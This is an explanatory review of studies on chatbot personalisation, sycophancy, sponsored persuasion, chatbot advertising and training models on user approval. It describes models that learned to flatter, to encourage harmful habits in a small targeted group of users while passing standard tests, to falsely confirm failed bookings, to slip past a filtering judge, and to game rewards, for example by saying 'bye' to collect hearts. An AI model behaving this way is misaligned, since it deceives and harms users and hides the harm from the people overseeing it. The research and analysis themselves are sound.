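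In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

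Somebody else's profile made little difference, which shows that the effect depends partly on the profile matching the user, not just on having personal details. Many of the earlier experiments lacked this comparison. The effect also weakened when a long stretch of unrelated maths and science came between the profile and the message, leaving agreement only 2.4 points above its usual level. These tests were artificial, so we can't tell from them how often real users get undeserved agreement.

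Personal details can also make a model more likely to disagree. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with and without a description of the user. When someone asked for personal advice, the description made the models more comforting but more likely to question how the person had framed the problem. In debates, it made them more open to the user's position. In a longer test, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when opponents argued from personal experience than when they used generic challenges.

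The result for advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the challenges were good, because tracing someone's problem to their personality can sound perceptive whether or not it is true. Kelley and Riedl paired each question with a randomly chosen description, so a model that gave this kind of explanation was using traits invented for somebody else.

### What a disclosure is useful for

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he always gives in when his brother gets angry. If he later asks for help with a conversation with his brother about their father's care, that is probably the most useful thing the chatbot could know. It can suggest that he write his points down first, or talk by phone so that he can end the call. But the same disclosure shows that pressure works on him, and if the chatbot has memory, the disclosure could still be in the model's input months later, when he is deciding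 whether to buy something.

The evidence that remembering improves advice is weaker than one might expect. People in *Tailored to you* did not find the personalised versions more appropriate than the control version, and their ratings of usefulness rose no faster. Each conversation may have given the control version enough information. Average ratings could also hide a large benefit to a few people. Memory makes little difference in most conversations, but if a woman mentions on Monday that her husband hits her, a chatbot with no record of this on Friday might advise her to sit down alone with him and be honest about her feelings, which could put her in danger. The trial also did not measure whether anyone's relationships improved.

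The trial provides even less evidence about the risk, because its chatbot had nothing to sell and no opinion to promote. It found that personalisation didn't increase reliance on impossible suggestions, but that is little evidence of what an operator with a product could do with the same summaries. A history of someone's relationships would probably offer more material for a pitch than the questionnaire answers that Rahman and colleagues' chatbot used.

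Chatbots can do harm even when nobody intends it, since the models in the agreement tests had no instruction to flatter anyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems could leave out or rewrite the profile when a question calls for correction. That could work well for factual questions, where the person's life story is usually irrelevant. It is harder for the man with the angry brother, because his profile contains a fact needed to advise him, but using it may also make the chatbot more likely to tell him that the quarrel is all his brother's fault.

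## A shopping assistant with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a chatbot that, unlike Google DeepMind's relationship adviser, had something to sell. Its two experiments involved 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, either on an ordinary search page or by talking to a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw to be sponsored, and only one group knew this beforehand.

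When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade shoppers to take sponsored books, 61.2% of shoppers did. It is less clear how much of this came from the chatbot adapting to the shopper.

### Five versions of the shop

The researchers measured whether people chose a sponsored book, whether they then kept their book or swapped it for $1, and whether they noticed that the system favoured certain books. People chose again whether to keep or swap their book after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

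| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat told to persuade | Showed them first and argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
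| The same, with labels and a warning | Also marked them "Sponsored" | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chat told to persuade and hide its intent | Argued for them more discreetly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

In the chat versions, the model turned the person's request into a search of the catalogue. The search returned the five closest matches, and the software marked one of them as sponsored. The sponsored book therefore already roughly fitted the request, and the model only had to steer the person towards it over the other four.

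### What the instruction to persuade changed

The most informative comparison is between the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first and the one instructed to persuade. Both had the same layout and showed the sponsored book in the same position, so the 34.4-point difference comes from the instruction. If the sales talk discouraged nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it persuaded almost half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a book that wasn't sponsored.

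The paper's headline finding is that AI persuasion "nearly triples" the rate at which people choose sponsored products compared with search. That is correct, but placement on the search page had barely any effect. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, and people using the search page picked one 22.4% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing search with a neutral chatbot added another 4.4 points, which could also be chance. So a conversation gave the sponsor little advantage until the model was instructed to sell.

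No participants used a search page with sales copy. A page with enthusiastic descriptions of the sponsored books and dull ones of the rest might have produced much of the same effect without any conversation, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

All five models followed the instruction, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them. But each version had only about 80 people per model, so the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

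### How much people cared about the choice

Most people didn't value their book highly. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, but roughly two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

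The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign of conviction, because people who had merely given in to pressure should have been quick to take the cash. But the result would be the same if most people thought several of the books were about equally good. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, too, tailored arguments changed how people ranked the companies without detectably changing how likely they were to invest in them.

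The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can easily sway a choice between similar products. It is much weaker evidence that an assistant can persuade people to spend money they would otherwise have kept. The researchers predicted that more people would keep their book after using the chat versions, but this didn't happen. Chat users were more satisfied with the experience than search users, but no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

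A sponsor might not mind, since a publisher gains when a reader picks its thriller over a rival's, even if total thriller sales stay the same.

When people learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion versions. About a third had initially kept it, so roughly one in seven of those people switched to the cash. Salvi and colleagues attribute this to a reaction against manipulation, but the share also fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, which hadn't argued for anything. The fall may have been larger after persuasion simply because more than twice as many people were holding a sponsored book as in the neutral version. Even so, it was only about one and a half times as large.

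### What people noticed

The detection score is easy to misread. After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had noticed some then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. In the version told to persuade, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

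0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

The 17.9% is an average score, although Salvi and colleagues also describe it as the share of participants who identified the promoted books. It is low mainly because few participants suspected anything. Those who did usually identified the promoted books correctly.

Telling the model to hide its intent reduced the share of people who reported bias to 14.6%, but it also cut the model's advantage over neutral placement to about 40% of what open persuasion achieved. Concealment makes more sense for an operator that worries about its reputation than for one that cares only about the immediate sale, since more than three quarters of people didn't notice open persuasion either.

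### The test of "Sponsored" labels

One group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label next to those products. This group chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less than the group without labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

Labels may still have some effect. Given the margins of error on the two figures, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also belonged to separate experiments, run in January and February, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people between them. But labels are fairly clearly not a complete remedy, because even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter when the chatbot stayed neutral.

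The labelled group's detection score was only 35.1%, even though they had just seen the word "Sponsored" beside the sponsored books. This may be because the researchers asked about bias, and someone can see a label without concluding that the chatbot is biased. A shopper who recognised a book as an advert but saw nothing wrong with that would have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but didn't consider it when judging what the chatbot told them.

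A label shows shoppers which book is sponsored, but not that the model wrote a caveat about the book next to it because that book has no sponsor. The model sometimes even promoted a book by presenting its sponsored label as a sign of quality.

This version is hard to call manipulation under Susser and colleagues' account, because the chatbot's purpose wasn't hidden, though its treatment of the rival books arguably was. It fits Klenk's account better, because sponsorship was random and so the chatbot promoted books regardless of whether they suited the reader.

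### How the models sold the books

The researchers defined eleven sales techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three newer language models checked every description in the persuasion chats for each technique, and the researchers counted a technique only when all three found it. On a sample of descriptions, these judgements closely matched those of two human coders.

The models used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, 96 percentage points more often than for the other books. They also more often linked sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes (65 points), made plausible claims about their reception that the catalogue didn't support (43 points), and cited their popularity (33 points). Demonstrably false claims were rare (3 points).

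Models gave the other books caveats or warnings 55 percentage points more often than the sponsored books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Suppose someone asks for a fast-moving spy novel. The assistant might explain at length why the sponsored book suits the request, mention that a second book starts slowly, and describe a third only as "a Cold War thriller". Each sentence could be true, and the reader would still get a distorted picture of the three books.

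### Was it the tailoring?

The links to the shopper's tastes are adaptation in the plainest sense, since the model used what the person had just typed. Salvi and colleagues estimated how strongly each technique went with success. In simplified form, their model is

chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

Each Δ measures how unevenly the chatbot used one technique in a conversation. For tailoring, it is 0 if the chatbot tailored sponsored and other descriptions equally often, and 1 if it tailored every sponsored description and none of the others. The matching β is the difference in success associated with going from 0 to 1. The baseline allows for the version of the shop and the language model. Three techniques had a statistically significant association:

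| Technique | Gap when told to persuade | Gap when also told to hide it | β, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats about rival books | 55 | 38 | 20.9 (10.9 to 31.0) |
| Flat descriptions of rival books | 42 | 8 | 18.9 (7.7 to 30.0) |
| Links to the shopper's tastes | 65 | 33 | 11.8 (3.8 to 19.8) |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuade people more by disparaging the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. The estimates point that way, but their intervals overlap so much that it is uncertain which tactic has the larger effect. The study also couldn't fairly test superlatives, the most common kind of praise, because the models used them for almost every sponsored book, which left hardly any conversations without them for comparison.

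The 11.8 points do not estimate the causal effect of tailoring, because the researchers randomised the instruction to persuade but did not control when the models tailored their replies. In the notation used earlier, they varied the goal but not the history. The model could read everything the shopper wrote in every chat version, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model has to sell without that information.

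Because the sponsored book is chosen at random, it may fit the request well or poorly, which makes the effect of tailoring hard to measure. If someone asks for a locked-room mystery set in Japan and the sponsored book is exactly that, the model can easily link it to the request, but the person would probably have chosen it anyway. If the sponsored book is the weakest of the five matches, the model has less to link to the request and the person has less reason to want the book. People would then choose the sponsored book more often when the model tailored its pitch, even if tailoring had no effect. Caveats have the same problem because they are easier to write about books that fit the request less well.

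But the figure could also leave out some adaptation. A remark that a rival book "may be slower than you like" counts as a caveat, although it depends on what the shopper said about pace. Even if the 11.8 points are accurate, an average gap of 65 points would account for about 7.7 points of success, less than a quarter of the difference between neutral and persuasive chat.

Like several of the earlier experiments, this one lacks a group in which the assistant bases its sales talk on somebody else's messages. The catalogue search for that group would still have to use each person's real request. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly measure whether people like irrelevant books.

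Tailoring might matter more in a real shop. Sponsors in the study couldn't choose their readers, but a real advertiser could pay to promote its Japanese mystery only to people who ask for one. Salvi and colleagues expect such targeting to make persuasion more effective, and they are probably right. More of the people who took the sponsored book would also get something they wanted.

### Ads in ChatGPT

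OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, the day Salvi and colleagues started their second experiment. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Only people on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan see them.

These ads work differently from the persuasive book assistant. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, they usually appear below the answer with a label. They run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad under its answer, so a user who wants to ask it about the ad has to share the ad through a menu.

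So the same conversation feeds two separate choices:

reply = g(history, goal)

ad = h(history, advertisers' bids, the user's settings)

OpenAI is in effect promising that bids are not an input to g. If so, the closest version of the book experiment is the neutral chatbot, which still included the sponsored book among its recommendations. The 61.2% figure is not a sound estimate for an ordinary ChatGPT ad.

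Outsiders can't inspect g directly, but OpenAI's product would allow a rough check. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions many times with ads on and off and compare which products the answers recommend. This test would miss any influence that affected the answers equally in both settings.

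ChatGPT's ads adapt to the user. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad chosen using that question, their rough location and their device. If the user has personalised ads switched on, the ad system can also draw on past chats, memory and the ads they have clicked or hidden. It can read ChatGPT's personalised answers too, so a remembered fact can reach it through the reply.

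OpenAI presents this to advertisers as the product's attraction. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company points out that people disclose their needs to ChatGPT by telling it "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) describes older methods that OpenAI has also added, including targeting by place and "custom audiences". On most ad platforms, a custom audience is a group of people the advertiser defines in advance, often from a customer list. An advertiser can therefore combine segmentation with what someone is typing at that moment.

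The ads also have a feedback loop, which doesn't affect the replies. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, and tracking tools report what people do on the advertiser's website. The system can then learn which ads get results in which kinds of conversation. OpenAI cites one online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. This is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the example, it covers only one shop, and some of those customers might have bought from the shop anyway.

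In the earlier example, a woman needs a loan by Friday because of her landlord. Under OpenAI's rules, an advertiser couldn't reorder the loans in ChatGPT's answer in response to her remark, but an ad for a quick, expensive loan might appear underneath. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, among which it names personal health, mental health and politics, but not debt. Financial companies can advertise if they meet certain criteria, which may or may not exclude a lender like this one.

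She can turn off personalisation, stop the system from using past chats and memory, delete her ad data, and ask why she is seeing a particular ad. None of these stops the system from reading her current conversation. To prevent that, she has to use a temporary chat, which carries no ads, or leave the ad-supported service by paying more or accepting lower limits. OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at launch.

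### A sponsored chat after the click

A newer format is much closer to the book experiment. In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people talk to a business's chatbot after clicking its ad. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that the test involves selected advertisers in the United States. The user can explain what they want, ask follow-up questions and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI labels the conversation and keeps it separate from the original chat.

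Here the operator's goal is openly commercial, and the system receives the person's reply at every turn. The labelled book assistant is the closest comparison, but it differs in two important ways. People who click on an ad and start a chat have already shown some interest, so a high purchase rate wouldn't prove that the agent persuaded them. The book assistant was also presented as a guide to the whole catalogue, which made its faint praise of rival books so useful to the sponsor, whereas most people would expect a mattress company's agent to favour the company's own mattresses.

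The separation matters most for privacy and trust. OpenAI says that when someone messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages but none of the person's other chats. A shopper might still reveal a lot to the agent, especially if it asks. Zhan and colleagues found that people readily gave personal details to chatbots designed to collect them, and in a sponsored chat those details would go to the seller.

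### Meta's chats and Meta's ads

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses people's AI chats to choose ads they see elsewhere. Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025) that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's text and voice exchanges with its AI features to select the posts, videos and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta was still doing this in late 2026. That year, a working group at Japan's communications ministry found that Meta used adults' conversations with Meta AI for advertising, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026).

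This turns a conversation into part of a profile. The chatbot's answer about hiking needn't change, and the commercial use comes later, in another app, which makes it harder to notice than an ad under an answer. Someone who sees boots advertised beside a chat about trails can guess the connection, but if they see the ad on Instagram three days later, there are many other possible explanations, such as a video they watched or a friend's holiday photos.

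Meta began notifying people about the change by email and in its apps ten weeks before it took effect. People can adjust their ads and feeds through settings such as Ads Preferences, but in the announcement Meta mentions no setting that excludes AI chats from ad selection altogether. If someone hasn't linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts, Meta won't use their WhatsApp AI chats to personalise those accounts.

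Meta also says it doesn't use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. OpenAI's rule instead limits where an ad can appear. Meta makes no such promise about posts and videos in its announcement. It is also unclear which conversations count as being about these topics. Someone who asks for recipes to break the Ramadan fast hasn't stated a religious view, but anyone could guess their religion.

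*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a plan to personalise Meta AI's replies using data that other businesses share about people's activity on their sites and apps. Meta already used this data for ads. The change was due to begin in July 2026 in the United States and several other countries. People can turn off the personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data.

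So data gathered for advertising can now affect Meta AI's answers, whereas OpenAI says its ads do not affect answers. This doesn't mean that businesses can pay for a favourable reply. If a man has been looking at tents on a shop's website and asks Meta AI for ideas for a weekend away, it may suggest camping. He may be glad of the idea, but he couldn't easily tell that it came from his browsing.

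## Training on user approval: a model that learns whom to mislead

The book assistant pushed sponsored titles because researchers had instructed it to. A model can also learn to steer people without being told to, if its developer rewards it for replies that users like. Users mostly like good answers, but some also like to be told that one more bet won't hurt. A model that can recognise those users can get their approval by saying this only to them.

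*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a model trained on user approval learned which users to mislead. Five months later, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. The flattery came partly from training the model on their approval.

### The training loop

Developers have long trained models on feedback from paid annotators. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general. When the feedback comes from users, the person judging the reply is the one in the conversation, and the model's input may contain a lot of information about them.

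Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated a cycle:

1. The model replies to simulated users, whose situations another language model has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software treats the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
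4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

The updated model then talks to a new batch of users. In the notation used earlier, a reply is g(history, goal). Nobody specifies the goal here, but training gradually builds whatever earns high ratings into g. Users also rate replies immediately, so someone who enjoys being encouraged to gamble gives a thumbs up long before their bank statement shows any losses.

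### What the model learned in four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Bookings | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the person out of booking |
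| Advice on actions | A good experience after trying something risky | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, despite the model's earlier safety training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and said it was proud of her. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training.

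In the booking setting, users didn't have to be vulnerable to be misled. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, so even a careful person would approve of a message confirming their flight. The ratings therefore rewarded the model for falsely confirming bookings.

### The 2% result

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with gambling would mark it down if it told them to keep gambling. To make the simulated therapy-style conversations more realistic, Williams and colleagues divided the users into a susceptible group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a larger group, who didn't.

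Each conversation began with background notes on the user's job, history and character, like those a product with memory might supply. The notes suggested that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users shrank.

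A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a share s of users is susceptible, and encouraging a harmful habit gains one point of approval from each susceptible user and loses one point from every other user.

average gain if the model encourages everyone = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

average gain if it encourages only susceptible users = s

If 2% of users are susceptible (s = 2%), encouraging everyone loses 0.96 points per conversation, so training would quickly eliminate this behavior. Encouraging only the susceptible users gains just 0.02 points, but no other user's disapproval offsets that gain. A model that couldn't adapt to its users would have had to give everyone decent advice.

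Because the notes made it obvious whom to target, Williams and colleagues also tested other cues, in experiments where half of the users were susceptible. In one, the notes mentioned color preferences instead of gullibility. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

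In another version there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they answered. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. The cue can therefore be arbitrary or come from the conversation itself, but these experiments don't show that such cues would be enough if only 2% of users were susceptible.

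### Why an average hides the harm

An operator that monitors its chatbot will probably look at the overall rate of harmful replies:

overall rate = s × rate among susceptible users + (1 − s) × rate among other users

Suppose the model harms half the people in a group that makes up 2% of users, and nobody else. The overall rate of harm is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. In 10,000 conversations, 100 would be harmful, all among the same 200 people. A model that harmed one person in a hundred at random would have the same overall rate but be much less worrying.

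Someone who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. A test that included no susceptible users would never find anything. Williams and colleagues had this problem with standard tests for flattery and toxic language, on which the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. The approval ratings, which the operator would watch most closely, had gone up.

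Splitting the results by type of user would reveal the problem only if the tester chose the right split, and a tester is unlikely to think of comparing people who like red with people who like blue.

### Safety training and a judge

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so an operator could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

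The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini was shown the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these replies through.

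The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings, where it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Asking the model for its reasons didn't help either. When the researchers had one trained model write out its reasoning before each reply, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, and the researchers needed forceful instructions to get more than vague answers. Still, the result suggests that a model's stated good intentions are poor evidence that its advice is good.

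### What the simulation leaves open

The models were small even for 2024, and the users were language models with instructions on how to rate replies. The researchers fixed the outcomes in some settings, so that bookings never succeeded and risky choices turned out well. They tested the 2% group only in the therapy setting, where the model replied once per conversation. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

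Williams and colleagues argue that none of this matters much if at least a few real users reward harmful replies. That is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it isn't evidence of how often it operates in real products. Real approval ratings are much noisier than simulated ones, and companies also train their models on many other things, which could drown out a gain as small as the 0.02 points in the example above.

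### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the new version agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

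OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

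The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was one of several possible causes. OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, but it did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the feedback-based reward. Its account was also an early assessment, written within a week of the rollback.

The failure of OpenAI's tests is better documented. The automated tests of the model looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the user trial's results. That trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which had helped cause the sycophancy.

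A later New York Times investigation was more critical of OpenAI. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that OpenAI overruled them when tests showed users kept coming back, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

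The April update alone can't explain those cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The update was also in general use for only a few days before OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and let volunteers try some updates early. It planned to give people more ways to choose ChatGPT's personality, a form of adaptation they would know about.

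### Did the update target anyone?

The rollback confirms that training on approval can help produce a model that its own developer considers harmful, and that such a model can look like a success because users are satisfied with it. It does not confirm the 2% result, because OpenAI described a fault in the default personality, which 500 million people a week were using, and neither of its accounts compares how the model treated different kinds of user.

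The closest thing to targeting in either account is the effect of memory. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Someone who had long confided in ChatGPT may well have received a more harmful version of the same flattery, but that could happen even if the model had not learned to single out such people.

The flattery was also easy to notice, which is probably why it lasted only a few days. If the update had flattered 2% of users and treated the rest normally, far fewer people would have complained, and the user trial would still have looked good.

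### How often real people reward bad replies

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A language model flagged those that could distort the user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more approval than average. People who had acted on Claude's suggestions against their own values, for example by sending a message it wrote that they later regretted, gave much less. So people mark a reply down once they notice the harm, but many never notice it. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated better replies, so the comparison doesn't prove that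 people prefer harmful ones.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people would prefer while favouring helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts chosen to elicit replies that take over someone's judgement. This did not reduce the number of harmful replies, or increase it much. Ordinary training with a preference model may therefore be less dangerous than training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't solve the problem.

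Human preferences for agreement are often weak. In three large datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected:

| Source of the judgements | Preferred reply agreed more with the user | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Users voting on a public site (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% |

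In the remaining cases, the two replies agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users of the public site made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. Among the annotators in five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. The datasets contain different questions and replies, so this isn't a clean comparison of users with annotators, but it suggests that whom a developer asks matters a great deal.

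### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A weak preference can still have a large effect if a developer trains hard on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. If agreeing replies all earn one reward and correcting replies all earn another, their result comes down to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting the user, β is how strongly training optimizes for reward, and e is about 2.72. If a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before training and the gap is 0.5, it agrees 41% of the time after training with β at 1. With β at 4, it agrees 76% of the time, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

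The result also depends on how often the model agrees to begin with. A model that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7% with β at 4, so models should be hardest to corrupt on subjects they know well. They rarely know the subject that well when giving personal advice. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop agreement with false claims from increasing. A developer would first have to identify which claims are false, which is much harder for a family quarrel than for arithmetic.

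Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

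Training on approval can also make a model less honest when it cannot target individuals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each message had to please a whole audience, so the models could not tailor it to one person. Harmful content such as misleading sales claims or disinformation still increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, reflects one model's rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while the other model's rate fell.

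### Training on live users

Meta has tried approval training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained versions of its chatbot partly to earn the heart reactions that people can add to a message. In a live trial, the version whose training gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the ordinary chatbot. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

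The paper's introduction says that this was possible "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% scored 16% lower on helpfulness. A milder version gained 9.7% and lost 4% in helpfulness. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

The model also learned to get more hearts by saying goodbye. People often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Companion apps try to keep people who want to leave, but this chatbot pushed people to go because it was rewarded for hearts and not for time spent chatting.

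Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a small number of people who like sending hearts can shape the chatbot's personality for everyone else. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so they can't tell whether the model learned to treat the heart-senders differently.

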